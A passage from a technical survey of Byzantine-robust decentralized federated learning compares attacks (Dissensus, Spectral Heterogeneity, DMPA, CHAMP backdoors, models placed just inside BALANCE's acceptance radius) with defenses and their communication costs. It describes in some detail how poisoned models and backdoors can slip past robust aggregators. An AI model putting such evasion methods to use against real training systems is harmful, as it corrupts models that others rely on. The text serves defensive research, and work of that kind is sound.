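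Dissensus and Spectral Heterogeneity act differently on the row A–B–C with values 0, 0 and 3, if every client also has a Byzantine neighbor. Dissensus pushes along (0, −3, 3), moving B down and C up. Spectral Heterogeneity pushes along (−1.5, 0, 1.5), moving the two ends apart and leaving B unchanged. If both pushes have the same length, one further round of gossip averaging with a step size of 1/3 leaves a third of the Dissensus push and two thirds of the Spectral Heterogeneity push. Much of what Dissensus adds is disagreement between direct neighbors, which averaging soon removes.

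In both attacks, the attacker sends each client a different model and must know the honest models. Spectral Heterogeneity also requires a map of the honest subgraph. A real attacker may not have this map, but could guess where the split is in a network with an obvious bottleneck, such as a single undersea cable.

### Which rules withstood Spectral Heterogeneity

In the MNIST experiment described earlier, Gaucher and colleagues tested the Spectral Heterogeneity attack on two cliques of 13 honest clients, with eight links from each client to the other clique. CS+ withstood the attack, while ClippedGossip, GTS and IOS did worse than under Dissensus or ALIE. The ClippedGossip runs used the practical radius, so they tested a rule that clients could actually run.

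A simplified calculation, not from the paper, suggests why CS+ did best. Suppose the clients within each clique agree and the two cliques are one unit apart. The differences between a client and its eight neighbors in the other clique then sum to a pull of 8. The client's *b* Byzantine neighbors pull in the opposite direction, from whatever distance makes the attack most effective. The table gives the remaining pull.

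| Byzantine neighbors per client | GTS | ClippedGossip (practical radius) | CS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 6 | −4 | 1.1 | 2 |

The attackers defeat GTS by placing their models slightly less than one unit away. GTS then discards *b* models from the other clique and keeps the malicious ones, so each attacker both removes an honest model and adds a malicious one. At *b* = 4 the cliques stop approaching each other, and at higher *b* they move apart. ClippedGossip discards nothing, but its clipping radius is √(8/*b*) units, which is 2 units for two attackers, so each attacker can pull harder than an honest neighbor. CS+ limits every attacker to one unit, so the pull between the cliques disappears only at *b* = 8, where no rule can have a guarantee based on μ₂ and *b*.

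The client's 12 neighbors in its own clique do not help in this calculation, because the attackers push them in the same direction. In real training, these neighbors' models also differ slightly, which widens ClippedGossip's radius further.

Besides the single training runs, the researchers ran a pure averaging task with six random seeds. They say MNIST is easy to learn, so the network was probably the main obstacle to robustness, which favors an attack on the network. On CIFAR-10, higher training loss under Dissensus or Spectral Heterogeneity did not always mean lower accuracy.

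### Attackers with less information

*DMPA* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) needs far less information, because it assumes that the attacker knows only the models of the clients it controls. These clients pool their models, compute the matrix of correlations between the models, and project the models onto its main eigenvector. Each malicious model is the original with its signs reversed, plus this projection. Finally, the clients average their models but restore the unaveraged values for the 10% of parameters with the largest magnitudes, so that averaging doesn't weaken the attack.

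Feng and colleagues report that DMPA consistently outperformed earlier attacks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, in fully connected, star and ring networks. They used IID data, where a client's own model is a good guide to what honest models look like. A sign-reversed model is far from the original, so a filter with a tight radius may well reject it unless the projection changes it substantially. DMPA shows that attackers can do damage without seeing any honest model, but it threatens distance filters less directly than an attack that sends models close to the victim's own.

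CHAMP uses feedback to keep its malicious updates close to honest ones. McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, designed it to plant backdoors in federated learning with a central server. The attacker doesn't know the server's aggregator and can't see other clients' updates. It trains several small reference models, some with the backdoor and some without, and uses them to train a classifier that recognizes the backdoor's effect on a model's outputs. In each round, it applies this classifier to the server's new model. If the backdoor seems to be missing, the attacker makes its next update more like an honest one; otherwise, it strengthens the attack.

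CHAMP raised the success rate of backdoors by an average of 47.07% against nine robust aggregators. McGaughey and colleagues suggest that such attacks work because robust rules tolerate more deviation in directions where honest updates naturally vary, and because small, well-chosen changes to a neural network can greatly change its behavior. These results are for federated learning with a central server, but an attacker could get the feedback at least as easily in DFL, where it receives each neighbor's model directly and could test every victim separately.

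### The BALANCE benchmark

Fang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of aggregation rules for DFL, testing BALANCE against eight others. In the standard setting, 20 clients train a small neural network on MNIST for 2,000 rounds. Four of them are malicious, every client has ten neighbors, and about 80% of a client's data comes from one digit. The results are averages over ten runs.

One of the rules, LEARN, has clients exchange their updates several times per round and their models once, and applies the trimmed mean each time. In the Feature attack, malicious clients train on images with every pixel replaced by a random number. The table gives worst-client test error. This error was 0.29 when clients trained alone, and guessing gives about 0.90.

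| Rule | No attack | Feature | Krum attack | Trim attack | Adaptive | Dissensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Krum | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Median | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| FLTrust | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| LEARN | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
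| SCCLIP | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| UBAR | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| BALANCE | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Every rule except BALANCE did worse than training alone under at least one attack, and the trimmed mean and the median did so under all five attacks in the table. An attack aimed at one rule can do more damage to another. The Krum attack had no effect on Krum but raised the trimmed mean's error from 0.11 to 0.82.

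ALIE did little harm, raising the median's error from 0.14 to 0.18 and the trimmed mean's from 0.11 to 0.16. Fang and colleagues suggest that the attack is too generic for a decentralized setting.

FLTrust failed under the Trim attack even though it discards any model that points away from the client's own. Fang and colleagues describe their version as rescaling every model within 90 degrees of the client's own and weighting them all equally. BALANCE sets a much tighter limit on how far a model can differ from the client's own.

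UBAR's failure under the Feature attack is harder to explain. The attack makes crude models that should fail both of UBAR's tests, yet the error reached 0.90 even when only 10% of clients were malicious. In a variant where each client also aggregated its own model, UBAR's error was 0.26 under this attack and 0.25 without one. This may be because a client's own model always passes the loss test, so the client never has to fall back on the least bad neighbor. FLTrust's error under the Feature attack also fell from 0.90 to 0.11 when clients started from different models. These differences suggest that implementation details affect the results for this attack.

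In the backdoor attack, malicious clients multiplied their backdoored models by 20 before sending them. Under FLTrust, the error stayed at 0.10, but the trigger worked up to 73% of the time, compared with at most 1% under BALANCE. FLTrust shrinks the enlarged model back to normal length, which undoes the multiplication but doesn't remove the backdoor.

The failures were milder on a dataset of smartphone movements, where each of 30 clients holds one real person's data and trains a much simpler model. Under the Trim attack, the error was 0.17 for both the median and the trimmed mean, 0.12 for UBAR, and 0.05 for BALANCE.

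### Dropouts, skewed data and the attackers' position

Fang and colleagues also ran the benchmark with clients that each had a 20% chance of being offline in any round. In another set of runs, all clients stayed online but each had data for only three digits. The table gives worst-client error with and without the Trim attack.

| Rule | Dropouts, no attack | Dropouts, Trim | Three digits, no attack | Three digits, Trim |
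|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Krum | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Median | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| FLTrust | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| LEARN | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| SCCLIP | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| UBAR | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| BALANCE | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

When malicious clients sent only random noise, Krum, the trimmed mean, the median, UBAR and LEARN had errors between 0.10 and 0.15 with all clients online, but 0.90 with dropouts. One likely cause is that dropouts sometimes leave a client without an honest majority among its neighbors. If malicious clients drop out as often as honest ones, a client with two malicious neighbors out of ten will receive at least as many malicious models as honest ones about once in 2,000 rounds. With three malicious neighbors, this happens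 about 30 times in 2,000 rounds. A single round of extreme noise can ruin the client's model, which it then passes on to its neighbors.

When each client held three digits, much of the error for Krum, the median and UBAR was present even without an attack. These rules discard the models a client most needs, as they did in the earlier experiment with two cliques that held different digits.

The attackers' position in the network also mattered. On three random networks, each with four malicious clients out of 20, links between malicious and honest clients made up 16%, 22% and 32% of all links. Under the Trim attack, the trimmed mean's error rose from 0.39 to 0.55 and then 0.87 as this share increased, and the median's rose from 0.41 to 0.62 and then 0.88. BALANCE's error stayed at 0.10 or 0.11.

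A client that gives more weight to its own model is only partly protected. On the standard network, raising this weight, α, from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced the trimmed mean's error under the Trim attack from 0.80 to 0.43, still well above the 0.29 error of clients that ignored their neighbors.

### What the SCCLIP result measures

The benchmark's SCCLIP is probably the weaker rule from the previous section, which shortens a neighbor's whole model, rather than ClippedGossip, which shortens the difference between the neighbor's model and the client's own.

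The results fit the weaker rule. SCCLIP's error was only 0.11 under random noise, which makes a very long vector that this rule would shorten to a normal length. The rule would not change models of ordinary length that point in a harmful direction, which would explain the error of 0.91 under the Krum, Trim, adaptive and Dissensus attacks. Clipping the difference would limit those models' influence too, although too large a radius would also let them do damage.

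The experiment by Gaucher and colleagues is better evidence of ClippedGossip's weaknesses, since they did clip differences and Spectral Heterogeneity still disrupted training.

### Just inside BALANCE's radius

BALANCE's error in the standard setting hardly changed under any attack, as one would expect if it had rejected nearly all the malicious models. Fang and colleagues report that it withstood the adaptive attack even when 80% of clients were malicious. But BALANCE averages every model within its radius, regardless of how many there are or whether they all shift the average in the same direction. The benchmark therefore doesn't show what happens when attackers stay inside the radius.

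Rangwala and colleagues tested this by training 50 clients for 35 rounds on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits with 47 classes, with 30% of the clients malicious. The attackers placed their models at a chosen multiple of the acceptance radius. At 1.05 times the radius, BALANCE rejected the malicious models, and the error, here averaged over honest clients, was 0.29. At 0.95 times the radius, BALANCE accepted them and the error rose to 0.90. At 0.8 times, the error was 0.91, close to the 0.98 expected from guessing. At the same settings, BALANCE also accepted the malicious models in the ALIE and IPM attacks.

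These runs set γ, which determines the initial radius, to 2. Rangwala and colleagues call this BALANCE's published default, but that appears to be a mistake, because the BALANCE paper gives γ = 0.3 for all five of its datasets. Both papers use κ = 1 and α = 0.5 for the other settings, so the radius in the EMNIST test was almost seven times as wide as the one in the benchmark.

With γ = 2, the radius starts at twice the length of the client's own model, so a copy of that model with every sign reversed lies exactly on the boundary. A model of equal length at right angles to the client's own remains acceptable for about the first third of training. Honest neighbors in these runs never came near the boundary, so attackers at 0.8 or 0.95 of the radius are not hidden among honest models. The error of 0.91 mainly shows that γ = 2 is far too loose for this task.

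Rangwala and colleagues also repeated the attack at 0.95 of the radius with smaller values of γ. The error fell from 0.90 at γ = 2 to 0.57 at γ = 1 and 0.34 at γ = 0.5. They conclude that the weakness comes from the filter itself, not from setting γ = 2. The result at γ = 0.5 supports this, because the error is still above the 0.29 that BALANCE achieved by rejecting the attackers. But shrinking the radius to a quarter of its original size removed most of the damage, so the choice of γ still matters a great deal.

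Neither paper reports a test with models deliberately placed just inside the radius at γ = 0.3. Fang and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker that knew the rule, but they don't say how close its models came to the boundary. As a rough estimate, if 30% of the accepted models are malicious and lie together at 0.95 of the radius, they can move a client's model by 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.3, or about 4%, of its length in the first round. At γ = 2, the figure is 28%. A 4% push in the same direction every round would add up to the model's whole length after about 25 rounds if training did not counteract it. Honest neighbors' models would do little to correct this drift if the attackers were pushing them the same way.

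## What robustness costs in messages

With every filter described so far, a client has to download a neighbor's whole model before it can reject it. Rangwala and colleagues give the example of a client with 299 neighbors and a model of 60 million parameters. At four bytes per parameter, each model takes up 240 MB, so in every round the client receives

$$299 \times 240\ \text{MB} \approx 72\ \text{GB}$$

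before it makes a single decision. On a gigabit link this takes almost ten minutes. A substation with a 5-megabit cellular connection would need 32 hours. If 30% of the neighbors are malicious and the filter catches all of them, the client has downloaded about 21.5 GB for nothing. It also has to upload its own model 299 times, which is another 72 GB.

### No extra cost, but compared with what?

Fang and colleagues correctly list BALANCE as requiring no more communication than plain averaging. In DFL, both methods have every client send its full model to every neighbor once per round, and BALANCE adds only a distance calculation by the receiving client. Fang and colleagues also say that its communication complexity matches that of the best server-based methods, but this is true only per link, not per client. With a server, a client uploads one model and downloads one per round, whereas a BALANCE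 client with 299 neighbors sends its model 299 times and receives 299 models.

Honest clients that can all reach each other can also average their models while sending much less data. In butterfly all-reduce, a standard technique for training on many machines, *n* clients split the parameter list into *n* equal pieces, and each client takes charge of one. Every client sends each piece of its model to the client in charge of it, which averages the *n* versions and sends the result back to everyone. Each client therefore sends about one model's worth of data in each of the two steps, however many clients there are. For 300 clients and a 240 MB model, each client sends 0.48 GB instead of 72 GB.

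A distance filter can't easily use this shortcut because it compares whole models, and with the shortcut each client receives only one piece of every other client's model. A malicious client could also falsify the piece it is in charge of. On a well-connected network like the one in this example, a filter like BALANCE therefore needs 150 times as much communication as averaging with the shortcut. On a sparse network, the shortcut isn't available anyway, so the filter adds no communication.

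### Repeating the exchange until clients agree

Some methods send even more. LEARN, which the benchmark in the previous section included, comes from El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*. As Fang and colleagues describe it, clients in round *t* exchange and aggregate their updates, in the form of gradients, ⌈log₂ *t*⌉ times and then exchange their models once. Over the 2,000 rounds of the MNIST benchmark, the number of update exchanges is

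$$\sum_{t=1}^{2000}\lceil \log_2 t\rceil \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,2^{k-1} + 11\,(2000-1024) \;=\; 9{,}217 + 10{,}736 \;=\; 19{,}953$$

The 2,000 model exchanges bring the total to 21,953, which is 11 times as many as BALANCE makes. LEARN also assumes that every client sends to every other client. With 20 clients, that is 380 transfers per exchange, compared with 200 on the benchmark's ten-neighbor network. A full run on a complete network would take 8.3 million transfers, about 21 times BALANCE's 400,000.

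The repetition is meant to make honest clients agree. El-Mhamdi and colleagues define a task called averaging agreement, in which clients start with different vectors and are given a number *N*. They must shrink the largest distance between any two honest vectors by a factor of 2<sup>*N*</sup>, while moving the honest average by at most a constant *C* times the original distance. In round *t*, *N* is set to ⌈log₂ *t*⌉, so the clients' gradients end up at most 1/*t* as far apart as they started. In round 1,000, for example, at most a thousandth of the distance between gradients is left. The clients then exchange models, which halves the distance between the honest models. Each round therefore adds less new disagreement than the one before, and the honest models draw together. If *N* stayed fixed, each round could add as much disagreement as the last, and the models might never get closer than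 a certain distance.

As with repeated gossip, more repetition doesn't reduce the shift in the average.

*N* is a target, not a number of exchanges. One version of LEARN combines the trimmed mean with reliable broadcast and tolerates just under one third of clients being Byzantine. For 16 honest and four Byzantine clients, its formula gives *N* + 4 exchanges of gradients and five of models in every round. That comes to about 38,000 exchanges over 2,000 rounds, and each one is a reliable broadcast that needs extra messages. The 11-fold increase is therefore a low estimate of what the proof requires.

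LEARN needs a complete network because its proof relies on honest clients aggregating mostly the same vectors. A client can't wait for everyone, since attackers may stay silent, but if two clients each hear from 16 of the same 20, they share at least 12 sources. On a sparse network, two clients may share none. Repeating the aggregation doesn't help then, as in the earlier example, where the six clients could take medians forever without their vectors changing.

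El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured the slowdown on ten machines in one cluster with fast connections, using settings that tolerate one attacker. The version with reliable broadcast was more than ten times slower than plain averaging. A lighter version, which works only if fewer than one client in six is an attacker, cut updates per second by a factor of at most 1.7. That result was for IID data, where clients can skip the agreement on gradients. Both versions would presumably do worse on slow links.

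This extra traffic has not provided much protection in experiments. LEARN's worst-client error reached 0.69 in the benchmark. When Farhadkhani and colleagues trained 16 clients, three of them Byzantine, on CIFAR-10, LEARN's accuracy stagnated at around 10%, no better than guessing, even though each client computed 20 times as many gradients as with the other rules. They note that LEARN does not use momentum, which they consider a key ingredient of robustness.

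Some form of agreement is unavoidable. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that any algorithm that solves their version of the learning problem also yields a solution to averaging agreement. That result doesn't determine how many exchanges are needed, and Farhadkhani and colleagues use far fewer in their method, MoNNA, which combines NNA with momentum. If at most one client in 11 is Byzantine, their proof requires only one exchange of models per round. For any share below one fifth, the number of exchanges grows with the logarithm of the number of clients. In their experiments, one exchange was enough even with a fifth of the clients Byzantine.

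In each MoNNA exchange, every client still sends to every other, which amounts to the same 72 GB for 300 clients and the 240 MB model. Clients use signed echo broadcast, a relative of the reliable broadcast described earlier, and sign what they receive. Signatures are tiny compared with models, so they add little traffic, but clients need each other's public keys. Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge the high communication overhead and propose studying sparse networks and client sampling next.

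Repeated gossip on a sparse network multiplies the number of messages in the same way. With a spectral gap of 0.1 and no attackers, each node may need up to 44 exchanges with every neighbor to cut the squared disagreement to 1% of its starting value. If there are attackers, each exchange gives them another opportunity to bias the average.

### Checking the work at random

Clients could also keep the cheap butterfly average and look for cheating afterwards. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed a protocol called BTARD for volunteers who pool their computers over the internet to train a model on public data. One step works like this:

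1. Each client computes a gradient on a batch of examples that a public random seed determines. It cuts the gradient into *n* pieces and broadcasts a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of each.
2. The clients exchange pieces as in butterfly all-reduce. The client in charge of a piece combines the *n* versions with a clipping rule, so that no single version can pull the result far, and broadcasts a hash of the result.
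3. The clients jointly generate a random number that nobody can predict or control. This number sets a random direction, and each client broadcasts how much it contributed to each clipped sum along that direction. If a piece is correct, the contributions add up to zero.
4. The random number also turns a few clients into validators and assigns each of them another client to check. A validator recomputes that client's gradient and compares the hashes. If it reports a mismatch, everyone repeats the calculation, and the clients ban either the cheat or the false accuser.

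The hashes matter because they commit a client to its gradient before it knows whether anyone will check it. With 100 clients and five validators per step, an attacker has a 5% chance of being checked in each step, and more than half of the validators are honest on average. An attacker that cheats in every step therefore has at most about an 8% chance of lasting 100 steps, while one that cheats less often is less likely to be caught but does less damage.

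Each client transfers on the order of *d* + *n*² data, where *d* is the number of parameters and *n* is the number of clients. For 300 clients and the 240 MB model, this is about half a gigabyte for the model, plus roughly 90,000 hashes and numbers that add only megabytes. Most of the overhead of robustness is now recomputation. The protocol tolerates any Byzantine share below one half, and Gorbunov and colleagues tested it by training ALBERT-large, a language model, with almost half of the participants malicious.

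Attackers can still do some harm by abusing the expulsion rule. A client can expel any other client for violating the protocol, such as refusing to send data, but the client that expels another must leave too. Seven attackers among 16 clients could each expel an honest client, leaving two honest clients to finish training.

BTARD's main limitation is that it needs public data, because a validator can recompute a gradient only if it has the examples. A utility that wants to keep its sensor data inside each substation therefore cannot use it. Public data also makes BTARD's strong result possible, since it avoids the error floor that comes with non-IID data.

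Other systems, such as BRFL and B2DFL, record the training on a shared ledger that participants can audit later. Rangwala and colleagues note that every client, including those on slow links, must then also take part in a consensus protocol. This communication is in addition to the full models that clients still exchange.

### Giskard's committees

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) computes a median of all clients' models without showing any client's model to anyone. It finds the median through a series of yes-or-no questions about each value. Suppose the values are the five from the background section, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100, and that all values must lie between −100 and 100. The first question is whether the value is at most 0. None are, so the median is higher. The second is whether the value is at most 50. Four are, so the median lies between 0 and 50. Ten questions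 narrow it down to an interval about 0.2 wide. The malicious 100 counts as one "no" each time, just as a 51 would have on the second question.

Each client answers for all parameters at once. It splits every answer into random-looking shares and gives one to each member of a small committee. A few members can't reconstruct the answer, but the whole committee can check that it is either 0 or 1 and add it to the others. The committees form a tree, and each passes its total to the one above it. The top committee adds random noise to protect privacy, reveals the count and announces the next question. At the end every client has the same result, so a client with many malicious neighbors is no worse off than the rest.

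This requires stronger assumptions than a distance filter does. Fewer than a quarter of the clients can be Byzantine, and the attacker must choose which ones to corrupt before the protocol starts. Clients need public keys, messages must arrive within a known time, and clients must be able to reach their committee members wherever they are in the network.

In Giskard, each client's traffic per question grows only with *d* log³ *n*. If one committee did all the work, its members' traffic would grow with *dn* log² *n*, and if all clients formed one committee, it would grow with *dn*². Touat and colleagues calculate that, with 10% Byzantine clients and ten questions, finding the median of a *single number* requires the busiest client to transfer 392 GB in a network of 1,000 clients and 1.99 TB in a network of a million. That is only about a fivefold increase, but sending a four-byte number directly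 to 999 other clients takes just 4 KB. Since traffic is also proportional to the number of parameters, Giskard looks far from practical for a 60-million-parameter model.

Communication volume also depends heavily on the number of attackers, because committees must be larger to keep attackers below a quarter of the members. With a million clients, 20% of them Byzantine, it rises to 3.09 million GB.

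Much of this communication is for privacy, which the other methods in this section don't offer. The result is still a median, so its robustness weakens on non-IID data. Touat and colleagues tested the rule without the encryption, with 25 of 100 clients running an IPM attack on MNIST. Accuracy was 97% when the clients' data was nearly IID, but 18% when about half of the clients had at least three quarters of their examples from one digit.

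### Asking a few random clients

A client can also reduce traffic by receiving messages from fewer other clients. A fixed sparse network does this but tolerates fewer attackers. Changing the neighbors in every round partly avoids that problem. RPEL (robust pull-based epidemic learning), the method of El Mrini and colleagues discussed earlier, takes this approach.

In each round, a client computes a gradient on its own data, updates its momentum and takes a training step. It then picks *s* other clients at random and requests their models. To get its model for the next round, it combines those *s* models and its own with a robust rule that tolerates up to $\hat b$ bad ones. In the experiments, this rule first replaces each model with an average of the models closest to it and then applies the trimmed mean. In the older "push" version of epidemic learning, clients choose whom to send their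 models to, which would let attackers reach every honest client in every round.

El Mrini and colleagues define the effective adversarial fraction, $\hat b/(s+1)$, as the largest malicious share in any honest client's draw over the whole run. It must stay below one half. To choose *s*, they simulate the draws of all honest clients over all rounds a few times, each time recording the largest number of attackers in any draw. They then take the smallest *s* for which the fraction is low enough.

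The simulation gives much smaller numbers than the formula. For 100,000 clients, 10% of them Byzantine, and 200 rounds, 30 requests per round are enough in the simulation. The formula gives 683 at 99% confidence, partly because it also keeps the effective fraction in proportion to the true one. But 30 requests leave little margin. A binomial calculation gives about a 6% chance that at least one honest client draws a malicious majority in those 200 rounds. If 20% of the clients were Byzantine, honest clients would draw a malicious majority more than 800 times. An operator who underestimates the number of attackers could therefore lose the guarantee.

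On CIFAR-10, El Mrini and colleagues trained 20 clients, three of them Byzantine. When each client contacted six others per round, the clients reached close to 75% accuracy under three different attacks, about the same as when each contacted all 19 others. This took less than a third of the traffic, and the reduction is greater in larger networks. With 300 clients, 30 of them attackers, contacting 20 others per round keeps an honest majority for every client over 200 rounds with a probability above 99%. Each client then downloads 4.8 GB per round instead of 72 GB.

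El Mrini and colleagues also compared RPEL on MNIST with CS+, GTS and ClippedGossip on fixed random networks that exchanged the same number of models. RPEL was more accurate, especially on the sparsest networks, and its worst client did consistently better, since no client is stuck with the same bad neighbors for the whole run. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the fixed networks, because they did not check whether the honest clients in those networks were connected well enough for the aggregation rules' guarantees to apply. They argue that this is more realistic, which seems right for networks not designed with attackers in mind.

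RPEL's theoretical guarantee is weaker when clients contact fewer peers. The bound on the error left after training is of the order of $(\hat b+1)/(s+1)$ times the variation between clients' gradients. With 10 attackers among 100 clients, this factor is 11/100 if every client contacts all the others. If each client contacts only 15, $\hat b$ is 7 and the factor is 8/16, more than four times as large. The MNIST experiment with these numbers still reached very high accuracy, so the bound may be pessimistic.

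The method needs a network in which any client can reach any other. It also assumes that rounds are synchronized and that someone knows how many attackers to expect. If honest clients can be slow, attackers can hold up training by delaying their replies. El Mrini and colleagues leave this problem open.

### What a server can remember

Small samples are a problem for servers too. In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026) studied a server that contacts only some of its clients in each round. One experiment had 25 clients, five of them Byzantine. If the server contacts each client with a probability of 10%, it reaches 2.5 clients per round on average, and the Byzantine clients it reaches outnumber the honest ones in about one round in 13. With a probability of 50%, this happens about once in 2,200 rounds. In the experiments, ordinary methods with a robust aggregator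 collapsed in the first epoch (pass through the data) at 10%, and within about four epochs at 50%.

Their method, DeMoA, has the server keep the latest momentum of every client. It aggregates the new values from the clients it has just contacted together with the stored values of all the others. The aggregator therefore always sees 25 inputs, five of them Byzantine, even if everyone the server contacted in that round was malicious. The stored values are out of date, so the server shrinks them a little in each round:

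$$m_i \leftarrow (1-a p)\,m_i + \begin{cases} a\,g_i & \text{if the server contacts client } i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $g_i$ is the client's new gradient, *p* is the probability of contact and *a* is the momentum setting. DeMoA sends no extra messages and had the best accuracy in most of the tests, although it did poorly with some aggregators. Otsuka and colleagues proved that contacting fewer clients does not raise the order of the error floor caused by attackers and non-IID data. In DFL, by contrast, the known floors rise as the network gets sparser.

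Giving every DFL client such a memory is difficult for two reasons. First, the stored values for 300 clients and the 240 MB model take up 72 GB, which may fit on a server but probably not on a substation gateway. Second, stored values are useful only if they are close to what the clients would send now. At a server, they differ only because the shared model has changed slightly since they were sent. In DFL, each client computes its momentum on its own model, so a stored value can be wrong both because it is old and because its sender was training a different model. With 20 random requests per round, a client would also receive a value from any particular one of the 299 others only once every 15 rounds on average.

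### The costs side by side

Where a figure can be calculated, the table gives it for 300 clients and the 240 MB model. The LEARN figure is for round 2,000 and uses Fang and colleagues' method of counting exchanges. The RPEL figure is based on 30 attackers and 200 rounds.

| Method | Received per client per round | Example | Required network | Required knowledge or resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
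| BALANCE | One model per neighbor | 72 GB with 299 neighbors | Honest clients connected | Two radius settings, number of rounds |
| LEARN | ⌈log₂ *t*⌉ updates and one model from every other client | 861 GB | Complete | Limit on attackers |
| MoNNA | One model from every other client, or more if over 1/11 are Byzantine | 72 GB | Complete | Limit on attackers, public keys |
| BTARD | About two models' worth, plus *n*² small values | 0.5 GB | Any client can reach any other | Everyone's training data, public keys |
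| Giskard | Of the order of *d* log³ *n* per question | 392 GB for one parameter and 1,000 clients | Any client can reach its committees | Public keys, time limit on messages, under 1/4 Byzantine |
| RPEL | *s* models | 4.8 GB with *s* = 20 | Any client can reach any other | Numbers of clients, attackers and rounds |
| DeMoA | One model, if contacted | 0.24 GB | Server | 72 GB of server memory |

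## Why compression and robustness conflict

RPEL saves traffic by having each client ask fewer others for their models. Clients can also shorten each message by rounding every number to a few bits (quantization), sending only some of the numbers (sparsification), or sending a short vector computed from all of them. According to *Communication Compression for Decentralized Learning with Operator Splitting Methods* (2022), gossip averaging without attackers reaches almost the same accuracy with compressed models as with full ones. Robust aggregators are more sensitive to compression because they treat each model according to how much it differs from the others, and compression adds differences that have nothing to do with anyone's data.

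### Identical vectors, different messages

Suppose 11 honest clients all hold the same vector of ten ones, and each may send only one number. Each client picks a coordinate at random and sends its value multiplied by ten, and the receiver fills in zeros everywhere else. In general, a client keeps *k* of *d* coordinates and multiplies them by *d*/*k*. This makes the message correct on average, but any single message is far off. The expected squared error is

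$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C(x)-x\rVert^2=\left[\frac{k}{d}\Big(\frac{d}{k}-1\Big)^2+\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\right]\lVert x\rVert^2=\Big(\frac{d}{k}-1\Big)\lVert x\rVert^2$$

where *C*(*x*) is the vector that the receiver reconstructs. The first term in the brackets comes from the coordinates that the client keeps, and the second from those it drops. In the example, the squared error is 9 × 10 = 90, so the error is three times as long as the vector itself.

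Plain averaging removes most of this error because the clients choose their coordinates independently. The mean of *n* messages has an expected squared error of 90/*n*, which is about 8 for 11 clients and 0.09 for 1,000.

The coordinate-wise median does much worse. It is nonzero in a given coordinate only if at least six of the 11 clients pick that coordinate, which has a probability of 0.03%. The median is therefore almost always zero in all ten coordinates, and training makes almost no progress even without an attack. More clients make a nonzero median even less likely.

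The distances between messages also become uninformative. Two honest messages that cover different coordinates are 14.1 apart, although the original vectors were identical. A malicious client that sends −10 in one coordinate is also 14.1 away from every honest message that covers a different coordinate, so its distances look much like those of an honest client. Compression also raises the variance of the honest inputs from zero to 90, and most robustness guarantees tie the permitted error to this variance.

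*BROADCAST* (Zhu and Ling, 2021) analyzes this effect for training with a server. If the server takes the mean and no client attacks, compression requires smaller learning steps but doesn't increase the final error. If the server uses the geometric median to protect against attackers, compression noise weakens that protection. Zhu and Ling assume that malicious clients also compress their messages, since a full-length message would identify them as malicious.

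### Two repairs for training with a server

A client can send corrections instead of whole gradients. BROADCAST does this, and so does Byz-DASHA-PAGE, a later method by Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning*. The server and client *i* both hold the same estimate $g_i$ of the client's gradient. In each round, the client computes a fresh value $h_i$ from its data and sends the compressed message

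$$m_i = \mathcal{Q}\big(h_i^{t+1}-h_i^{t}-a\,(g_i^{t}-h_i^{t})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is the compressor. Both ends add $m_i$ to $g_i$, and the server applies a robust rule to the estimates for all clients. The difference $h_i^{t+1}-h_i^t$ passes on what has changed since the last round, and the rest closes a fraction *a* of the gap that earlier compression left.

Suppose that the gradients in the example stay at ten ones, the server's estimates start at zero, and *a* is 0.05. Because of the multiplication by ten, each message halves the gap in the coordinate it covers. After 100 rounds, a client has covered each coordinate about ten times, and the gap has typically shrunk to about a thousandth of its original size. The 11 estimates are then almost identical again, and the median works. Real gradients keep changing, but by less and less as training settles. Rammal and colleagues write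 that, in closely related methods, this effect leaves attackers progressively less room to "hide in the noise".

The bound on Byz-DASHA-PAGE's final error depends on the share of attackers and on how much the honest clients' gradients differ, but not on how strong the compression is. Stronger compression only increases the number of rounds. The bound for an earlier method, Byz-VR-MARINA, grows with compression, and its clients occasionally have to send full-length messages. In tests with 16 clients, three of them Byzantine, Byz-DASHA-PAGE converged faster and more accurately than Byz-VR-MARINA under four attacks. The task was small, logistic regression on a phishing dataset.

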